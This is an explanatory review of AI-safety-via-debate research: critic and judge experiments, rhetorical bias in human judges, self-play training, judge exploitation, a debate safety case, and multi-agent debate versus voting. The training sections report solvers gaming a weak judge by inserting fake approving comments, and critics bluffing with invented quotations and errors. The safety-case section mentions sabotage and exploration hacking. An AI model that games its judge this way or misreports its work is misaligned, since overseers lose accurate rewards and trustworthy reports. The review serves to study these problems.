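| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, then 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, then 100% |
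| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, then 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, then 53% |

Part of the first of these gains came from the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, consultancy did better and the gain shrank to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues trace the split to two conditions. One is that the critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone. This held in the three pairings that gained. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better.

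The judge also has to treat the criticism as a claim to check. When a critic named a failing input or a wrong square in a grid, the judges that benefited checked it. The gpt-oss judge mostly summarised both sides' arguments. It had checked solutions far more often when there was no critic, so the critic's opinion seems to have replaced its own checking.

Only three of the five pairings gained, and the gain depended on the critic checking solutions better than the judge did. A common argument for debate is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This was true in all five pairings, where models that solved 60–74% of problems could classify solutions with a score of 76–91%, so it does not explain why only some pairings gained.

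Most of the improvement came from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected stayed about the same. Approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones if the verdicts are to become rewards. Extra computation alone does not seem to explain the result, because on the programming problems a second independent consultant, which used as much computation as a critic, did not help the judge as much.

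Rebuttals made little difference in the successful pairings. When Elasky and colleagues removed them and showed the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect in 2024 when they cut debates from three rounds to one. In theory, every further turn lets the judge settle harder questions, but these tasks probably don't require arguing through a long series of sub-claims. One failing input is enough to show that a solution is wrong, and the proposer has no good reply to it.

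The experiment covered only five pairings, and in each one the two conditions either both held or both failed, so it cannot show whether one would be enough. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judges had in effect adopted the critic's ability. That is fine when the critic is trying to be right, as it was here, but the experiment did not test a critic that was trying to mislead. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to find out whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate. Developers can check this only on tasks with known answers, but they most want help with tasks whose answers are unknown.

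### People and models as judges

Most of these later experiments used models instead of people as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will lean towards the false statement. About half the human judges started with the right general belief about their topic and half with the wrong one. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns each, without knowing what the judge believed.

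The human experiments involved 507 people, each in only one experiment. Among those who read a debate and decided alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single consultant, who was assigned to argue for either statement, there was no real change in accuracy (51.25% before and 48.75% after).

The rise after debate is statistically significant but easy to overrate, because the debate group started well below chance. If the debate had only left everyone guessing at random, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the observed gain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The evidence for debate is stronger when other participants are included. People who read a debate before a group discussion improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this rise was not significant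 after correction for the number of tests. Across both groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, and 74.0% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

Results for model judges were inconsistent. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be statistical noise. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models' training data probably included the facts. These models started at about 85% or higher, which left little room for a debate to help, while people started near chance.

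To make the models' position more like that of the people, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold the right or the wrong general belief. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by seven points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by ten. Claude Sonnet 4 became more set in whichever belief it was assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the right belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the wrong one. These judges were told both to speak from the assigned belief and to revise it for good reasons, so they may have kept to it partly because of the instructions. The paper's title is too sweeping, since some of the models did correct themselves.

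### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also asked whether several judges do better than one. They grouped individual people's answers after the fact and counted them as votes. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Most of that gain came from the debate, since the same people judging alone already reached 61.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, as people who discussed the debate in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% afterwards.

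Discussion could make model judges less accurate. The researchers set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave two of them one belief and the third the opposite. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. A judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, against 8.2% for a judge in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the panel's accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%.

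Minority judges with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than those with the wrong one, even though they were more confident on average. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% in panels of three copies, and 16.5% and 8.6% in panels of seven. The difference was not statistically significant in a test on the three-judge panels that controlled for confidence, so it is better evidence that being right did not protect a lone judge than that being wrong helped one hold out.

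Panels of different models showed the reverse. In diverse panels of seven, correct minority judges gave way 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Diverse panels of three leaned the same way, but not significantly. Copies of one model probably find the same bad arguments convincing, which would explain why mixing models helps. But the diverse judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the personas. On this evidence, it is safer to collect independent votes after the debate and leave out the discussion, particularly if the judges are copies of one model. Models that debate in groups show a similar tendency to move towards the majority.

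### Rhetoric and human judges

A debate can also mislead through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had two models argue over who committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, before judges who had not read the story. The researchers then rewrote only one side's speeches in one of four styles: repeating an early framing of the case to anchor the judge on it, arguing at greater length, using logical fallacies, or using technical jargon. The rewritten speeches sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect, which separates the effect of style from the effect of arguing for the truth.

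Across 369 people, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is measured from a middle position, so a side's chance of winning was about 17 points higher when it used the style than when its opponent did. Estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant on its own. Only 30% of judges could say afterwards which side had used a slanted style. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the rest chose it 63% of the time.

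The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of stylistic tricks in everyday debates, because Liu and colleagues first tried every rewritten debate on six models and kept it only if the style swayed at least one of them and pushed none the other way. No participant read an unopposed argument, so the study also cannot show whether these tricks would have helped a speaker more without an opponent.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, and the true accusation always came first in two of them and second in the other two. The gap may therefore be due to the second pair of mysteries being harder rather than to speaking order.

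### Do the results conflict?

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what the judges already knew. Model judges gained a great deal in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where they knew nothing about the stories, and little in Carro and colleagues', where they already knew most of the facts. Carro and colleagues also found no advantage for debate over consultancy with a model judge, whereas Kenton and colleagues had found one on every task. Carro and colleagues tested only one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell by about eight points after consultancy and six after debate. That is hardly enough to overturn the earlier finding, though it fits the pattern that both formats can make an informed judge less accurate.

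Liu and colleagues' result is compatible with a benefit from debate, because a judge can learn from an exchange on average and still lean towards the longer speech. Their judges' accuracy is harder to reconcile with earlier work. It was about 52% averaged over the two speaking orders, while the people in Khan and colleagues' study were right 88% of the time, also about stories they could not read. Differences between the tasks could explain the gap. Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotations and questions on which careful readers agreed. Liu and colleagues' judges had no quotation checker, and the rival suspect was the innocent person whom readers of the story had most suspected. High accuracy after a debate probably depends on evidence that the judge can trust and that points clearly one way.

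Whether a judge benefits from debate depends partly on its own ability. The very weak judges in these studies, Gemma 7B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, either gained nothing from a debate or lost accuracy. Judges about as capable as the debaters, such as Gemini Pro 1.5 judging copies of itself, had little to gain. A judge between these extremes can benefit even when the debaters solve far more problems than it can. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the grid puzzles alone but gained 14 points from a critic, because checking one square of a grid takes much less skill than finding the rule.

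The weakest judges may need a different format from debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to beat each other. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison covers only one pair of arguing models.

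As AI systems improve, the gap between debater and judge will widen. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such gaps by having language models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees the other. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to choose wrongly. This is encouraging because it suggests that two strong debaters roughly offset each other.

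The study then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model is 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, a chess rating system on which a 400-point lead means winning ten games out of eleven. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 13.5% for the next best game, but a debate judge who guesses at random succeeds half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. This suggests that debate barely helps a judge that far behind, and success levels off at around 50% as the gap widens further. These figures are only a rough guide to where an opponent stops helping, because Engels and colleagues extrapolated them from straight lines fitted to prompted models from early 2025, with 20 questions from each of four sets.

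## Training models in opposing roles

The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues was mainly about using the judge's verdicts to train the debaters through self-play, in which copies of a model compete and the results are used to adjust the model. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, compared the idea to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in a test, because a judge who falls for confident language during training also teaches the model to use it.

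Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments also have a more modest aim than the 2018 hope that both models would learn to tell the truth. In a post about the experiments, they explain that when the model goes into use, they keep only the solver's first answer and leave out the critic. The critic is there to make the training reward more accurate. They liken it to a defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the truth, and they accept that it may lie.

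### Early training with assigned sides

In 2023, an attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first gain. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model argued for assigned answers to questions about a story hidden from the judge. For each turn, the researchers generated two speeches, played out the rest of the debate from each, and trained the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

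After training, the model won 67% of debates against its other versions, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four points. A consultant trained to persuade the same judge unopposed also became more convincing, winning 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, whereas 98% of the quoted material in the consultants' second speeches had already appeared in their first. A different judge model largely agreed with the training judge about which debaters were most persuasive (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about consultants (0.51), so the consultants had apparently learned tricks specific to the training judge.

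Because the researchers assigned the sides, the training could teach the model to argue better but not to answer better.

### One model in both roles

In 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the solver chose its own answer. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both solver and critic with different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

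The judge's eight votes set the rewards. The solver receives r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If the solver wins six votes to two, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. If a stronger critique had changed two of those six votes, each would have received 0.5.

To train the model, the software picks one turn of the debate at random and generates several versions of it. It continues the debate from each version to a verdict and uses the resulting rewards to update the model. Because it picks the turn at random, about half of the updates come from playing the solver and half from playing the critic.

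Kenton and colleagues compared this with a baseline that had no critic and with a longer version in which the solver wrote a rebuttal. They also trained a solver on the true answers, to estimate the best result they could expect.

### Measuring judge exploitation

Judge exploitation, which papers usually call judge hacking, means winning the judge's approval through the judge's errors and not through being right. To detect it, Kenton and colleagues tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

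MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

Suppose a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right, and the judge approves 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.58. If the solver then learns to persuade the judge to approve 74 of the right answers and 23 of the wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.17. The judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 76%, while the solver's approval rate rises from 80% to 97%. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers.

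A falling MCC can be harmless, because a better solver may make subtler mistakes. Without a critic, however, MCC and accuracy both fell while reward rose, and that combination is much harder to explain as harmless.

### Higher accuracy and a slower decline

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the judge's MCC took much longer to decline. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge ((74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63)).

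The two-point gain is modest. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was truly higher, but they acknowledge that this is too high because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one. The 77.3% comes from a single run, so the 45% is approximate.

Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the slower decline. Stability matters because developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they cannot stop training at the right moment. But the critic may not be the only cause of the slower decline. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch, so each step taught the solver less about both mathematics and fooling the judge. The three baseline runs differed only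 in their random seeds, so they do not show how quickly accuracy would decline without a critic at the lower learning rate.

### What the solver and critic learned

The transcripts suggest that the critic also affected what the solvers and the judge wrote. Solvers trained without a critic began to insert comments into their solutions, written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

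In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the solver had to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed that the afternoon always starts with letter 9 and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are typed. The judge approved the solution, in which the solver also called the problem an "Easy win" and claimed that the critic could find no flaws, although this run had no critic.

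With a real critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. The solver did not show these habits even late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims, which often convinced the judge. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower bound and assumed the expression could equal it. The critic explained in under 100 words that no three positive numbers made this happen, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The critic also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections won a few votes but rarely a majority.

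Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic. Under the first, the critic was an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth, and had to either name the one error that changes the answer or confirm that the solution is correct. Under the second, it had to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If it found no error, it had to direct the judge to the part most worth checking instead of conceding.

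Training produced the same adversarial, nitpicking critic from both prompts. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because the reward favored objecting. If all eight votes would otherwise go to a correct solution, a critic that confirms it gets no reward, while one that sways a single vote with a quibble gets 0.125.

### Weaker judges and misleading players

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words. The solver's accuracy and the judge's MCC held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. Debate with a rebuttal and the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as debate without a rebuttal and the normal judge. In early tests with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped.

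The players did not narrow their disagreement to a point that the judge could check, so this result is weaker support than it appears for the theory, in which further turns let a judge settle harder questions. The judge was easily swayed, and the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in bold and capitals. The solver's rebuttal was just as emphatic and accused the critic of bad faith. The judge paid more attention to mathematical details when it saw a rebuttal, so the rebuttal may have helped mainly by offsetting the critic's rhetoric. Slower learning may have contributed again, since only a third of the updates now trained the solver's first answer.

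In another test, the solver had instructions to hide a subtle mistake in its work and persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training with the normal judge brought accuracy back to about its usual peak, and the solver came to ignore the instructions, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

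This recovery happened with and without a critic, so it can't be attributed to debate. The critic again helped keep accuracy from declining afterwards. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge never stopped inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge accepted its claims, though the solver's peak accuracy was roughly the same as in ordinary debate.

Kenton and colleagues call the prompt a mild stress test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not stop so easily.

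### Why the critic needed a word limit

All the debate results above depend on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for longer ones. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in their post that the solver's accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins whether or not the solution is right, correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward, so training stops favouring the correct ones.

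The critic has an advantage because it moves second and can tailor its attack to the solution, while the solver has to write something that will withstand any attack. Kenton and colleagues see some value in this, since it forces the solver to be very convincing, but they think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Even at 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, although the solver's accuracy remained stable.

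A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Word limits may also be hard to set on open-ended tasks, where there is no answer key. Developers could still spot a critic that wins every debate, but they would struggle to tell whether one that wins 40% of the time is winning too often.

A longer critique might not solve the problem either. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic with the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

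The judge's task may also contribute to the difficulty. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. Even after accepting that one step is wrong, the judge may therefore have to solve the whole problem to reach a verdict.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps when it classifies answers better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims. Training can apparently make the critic classify better, but it cannot make a frozen judge check more carefully.

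### Can the solver improve while the judge gets worse?

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment with more mixed results. It trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on easier mathematics problems, most of which the model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experimenters limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments, which left it room to improve. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and this exploitation worsened during training.

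A solver can learn from an increasingly unreliable judge because training depends on which solutions score higher than others. If a harsh critic lowers every score by a similar amount, better solutions still score higher and the solver keeps improving. Accuracy is at risk when the critic's success no longer depends on the quality of the solution. A developer who cares only about the solver's answers could therefore tolerate some exploitation of the judge by the critic, but it is hard to measure how much is safe without an answer key.

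### Does the critic need training?

A prompted critic would be cheaper than a trained one and would not learn to exploit the judge. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, tested this idea without training any models. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and recorded a weaker judge's estimate of the probability that each solution was correct. They then simulated training by drawing several solutions at random and keeping the one the judge rated highest. With ten draws, the top-rated of the 50 solutions has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The researchers selected critiques the same way, keeping the one that most lowered the judge's rating of the solution.

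Selecting solutions to programming problems without a critic made the solutions more convincing to the judge but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made essentially no difference to the solver's accuracy. A rebuttal helped on programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs written for the proof checker Lean. Giving the solver extra reasoning as long as the debate did not match debate's gains on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but it worked better than debate on the proofs.

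The finding about critics seems to conflict with that of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and sometimes worse. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Both findings can be right, since a frozen critic may be good enough when the solver makes only a few attempts, yet stop working after long training has taught the solver to get past it.

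Choosing the best of ten answers to one question also cannot reproduce tricks that a model learns on some questions and then uses on all of them. Such tricks are probably important, because Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from a judge carried over from training problems to new ones much better than rewards from an answer key. One explanation is that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

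Arcadia Alignment does not regard its null result as conclusive either. The main tests used only 28 questions, too few to detect small gains. The critics also could not reason privately, so they often raised false objections before finding a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them. For now, there is a stronger case for including a critic than for training it.

### The debate safety case

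A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a debate-trained agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the models close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. Models that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
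3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting is one in which that many errors cannot cause a disaster.

Buhl and colleagues did not think existing techniques could support a strong version of this argument. The later training experiments are relevant to three of the claims.

Kenton and colleagues offer weak support for the claim about near-best play. They played saved versions of the solver and critic against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the solver at about 40%, with no sign of the two cycling through strategies to counter each other. This suggests that training stabilised, but not that it found the best strategies. Buhl and colleagues also want evidence that the models are not deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn more reward,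 a behaviour called exploration hacking, but they did not know of a reliable way to get it.

The results are least encouraging for the claim that playing the game well means making few errors. The debate-trained solver still got about a quarter of the problems wrong, although most of those errors reflect the difficulty of the problems, since training on the true answers left 22.7% wrong. The critic's behaviour is more worrying, because the critic did well by bluffing in these experiments, and the safety case requires a game in which honesty is the best strategy for both players.

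Buhl and colleagues considered a different game, prover-estimator debate, which has stronger theoretical guarantees. But in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it on reasoning tasks with long texts and report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

The slower decline in accuracy matters most for the claim about errors during use. An agent that keeps training after release has far more time to learn how to exploit its judge, so a method whose accuracy peaks early and then falls would be unsuitable. However, Kenton and colleagues tested their solver on problems from the same collection it had trained on, whereas a research agent would keep facing new kinds of task.

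Whether the remaining errors are tolerable depends on how the company uses the agent. Buhl and colleagues propose running it in an isolated data centre that the developers reset regularly, so that successful sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent could get away with between resets.

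## How exchanging answers removes disagreement

In the training experiments, a critic received a higher reward for objecting, but group debate offers no such reward. Each model sees the others' answers and is asked to take them into account, and a model in the minority can end the disagreement by changing its own answer.

A model may be right to change its answer after seeing what other models answered. The change is sensible if the model makes it because an argument holds up, or because the others are reliable enough for their agreement to count as evidence. If the model would have switched to whatever answer the others gave, it is only conforming. These cases look the same from outside, but experimenters can partly separate them by checking whether the model would have changed its answer anyway, whether it follows wrong answers as readily as right ones, and whether the group decides better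 afterwards.

### The original results

In the standard form of group debate, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, copies of a model answer alone and then revise after reading one another's responses. They mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. On arithmetic with six numbers, debate was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a vote among copies that never saw one another's answers and 67.0% for a single copy. On school mathematics the figures were 85.0%, 81.0% and 77.0%, but the test had only 100 problems, so the four-point lead over voting could be chance. Debate also beat a single copy on general-knowledge exam questions, by 71.1% to 63.9%. They reported no vote for that test, although one would have been easy to take because the questions were multiple choice.

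In some debates, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. A vote on the starting answers could not do this, which is the best reason to let the models talk. Other debates converged on a wrong answer, which the copies then confidently affirmed. The copies updated in a roughly sensible way, quickly changing their answers on facts they were unsure about but resisting persuasion on facts that all of them had stated independently.

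### Debate against voting

Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with five copies of a model on seven tests. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 72.1% accuracy, and a vote among five copies averaged 76.9%. The best form of debate reached 73.8% after two rounds but fell to 70.5% after five, below a single copy. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single copy scored 62.0%, voting 72.4% and the best form of debate 69.9%.

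Debate did score higher on a few individual tests, such as commonsense questions with Qwen (85.7% against 83.0%). With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within about 1.5 points of each other on four tests.

Part of the conflict with the 2023 results may come from the earlier software for reading answers, which often failed to find the final answer in a correct response. When Choi and colleagues used it on school mathematics, debate beat voting, 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told each copy to state its final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate, 94.0% to 88.7%.

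### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a simple model of belief. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer and chooses each answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. It adds one to an answer's weight each time it sees that answer in a round, including when the answer is its own.

Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five give the right answer and two the wrong one. Adding these counts to the weights gives 9 and 6, which is still 60%. If four copies are right, each copy's chance rises to 67%. If only two are right, it falls to 53%. These gains and losses cancel out on average, so the chance is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

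Voting does help in this example. A majority of the five copies is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion, but only 67.5% of the time after one round. The same lucky or unlucky set of answers has moved all five copies in one direction, so their errors are no longer independent.

The proof requires each copy's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the copies it sees. Identical copies that all see one another meet this condition. A bigger simplification is that the theorem leaves out the reasons behind each answer. An answer adds one to a weight whether it comes from a flawless argument or a lucky guess. The theorem therefore describes a group that only counts answers, and it cannot show that real models do the same.

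The measurements fit the theory only roughly. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average Qwen copy's accuracy barely changed on most tests but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The first-round figures also appear to have been measured after the copies had exchanged answers once. A Qwen copy working alone solved 81.4% of the arithmetic problems, while the average copy in a debate solved 54.0% after the first round, a loss that a neutral process would not produce.

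In a study of judge models that refine their verdicts together, *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) proved that debate can beat voting under different assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) treats the two theories as complementary. Discussion neither helps nor hurts if models weigh all answers equally, but it improves the result if right answers get more weight. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), confidence scores can provide that extra weight if they are higher for right answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains models to criticise what they read, so that their private assessment leans towards the truth.

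The initial answers also have to include a right one for debate to find. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate beat voting in groups of slightly altered copies of one model, and that the gain was larger where the initial answers more often included a right one that the vote had missed.

Choi and colleagues estimated how much such a pull could help. When they used the answer key to stop copies of Qwen from abandoning right answers, the copies averaged 82.9% after five rounds of debate. Without an answer key, they tried having copies keep or adopt the majority's answer. This improved on ordinary debate but reached 76.3% at best, just short of a plain vote.

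In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), three small models judged other models' answers, then criticised and refined one another's verdicts. Accuracy fell in every configuration tested.

### Seven judges and 600 programs

Even when the majority wins, users can use disagreement to decide which answers to check. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how debate affects this disagreement. Seven judge models, each from a different company, decided whether each of 600 short programs was correct. They first judged alone. Then, in each of three debate rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts, anonymous and in random order, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again. Shu determined whether each program was actually correct by running it on a full set of tests.

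The main results cover the 291 programs for which all seven judges gave a readable verdict in every round. The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of these before the debate, 95.2% after one round, 98.6% after two and 99.3% after three. The majority was right about 91.8% of the programs before the debate and 92.4% after it, a gain of two programs.

Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. A user who relied on split votes to decide which programs to check would have caught two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

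In the first round, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority of the six peers. This is sensible for an individual judge, since the majority was right more than nine times out of ten on these programs. But when a dissenter joins a majority that was going to win anyway, the panel gains little and loses the warning that the dissent provided. The panel can therefore become less useful even when each judge updates sensibly.

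The judges differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. GLM-5-Turbo did so in 0.7% of cases and Doubao-Seed-1.6 in 26.1%.

### What the controls imply about persuasion

Shu reran the first debate round with different information in the prompt. If good arguments had persuaded the judges, removing the arguments should have left much of the disagreement in place. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

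| What each judge saw | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| The program only, first verdict | 43.2% |
| Random labels with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| No peers, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

A second look without peers produced about four fifths of the rise in unanimity seen in the real debate. Neither persuasion nor conformity can explain this, because the judges had nobody to follow. The second look may have removed careless errors or pushed the judges towards a shared default. Random labels led to less agreement than no labels, so the effects don't add up, and peers may have caused more than the remaining fifth of the rise in the real debate.

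Showing judges their peers' real verdicts, without reasons, raised unanimity by another six points. The judges may have used these verdicts as evidence or simply copied them, and this condition does not show which.

Showing judges the reasons as well as the verdicts raised unanimity by a further 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). This is little evidence of persuasion, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting it. The 400-character excerpts may have cut off an argument's decisive step, and some arguments may have convinced judges that would have followed the verdict alone. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug abandoned its finding and cited the majority's view rather than anything in the code.

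The random labels are weaker evidence of conformity than they seem, even though 89.5% of the changed verdicts moved towards the random majority. Shu gave each fake label an 82% chance of reading "correct", to match the judges' real verdicts. About 99% of the fake majorities were therefore for "correct", and judges that tend to approve code on a second look would have moved the same way without any labels. Making half of the fake majorities "correct" and half "incorrect" would distinguish conformity from this tendency.

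### Why one vote can change only a 4-to-3 split

Shu also tested whether an outside check could correct the panel. The check ran each program on a fixed fifth of the tests, and its pass-or-fail result replaced one judge's vote.

Replacing one vote on the panel changes each side's count by at most one, so a 5-to-2 vote becomes 4 to 3 at worst and the same side still wins. However accurate the check is, it can flip only a 4-to-3 vote, and only if it disagrees with the majority and replaces one of the majority's four votes.

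The seven judges split 4 to 3 on ten of the 291 programs before the debate, on two after the first round and on none later. Shu replaced each judge in turn on every program, which made 2,037 replacements per round. Eight replacements changed the panel's decision before the debate, all for the better, and none changed it after the first round.

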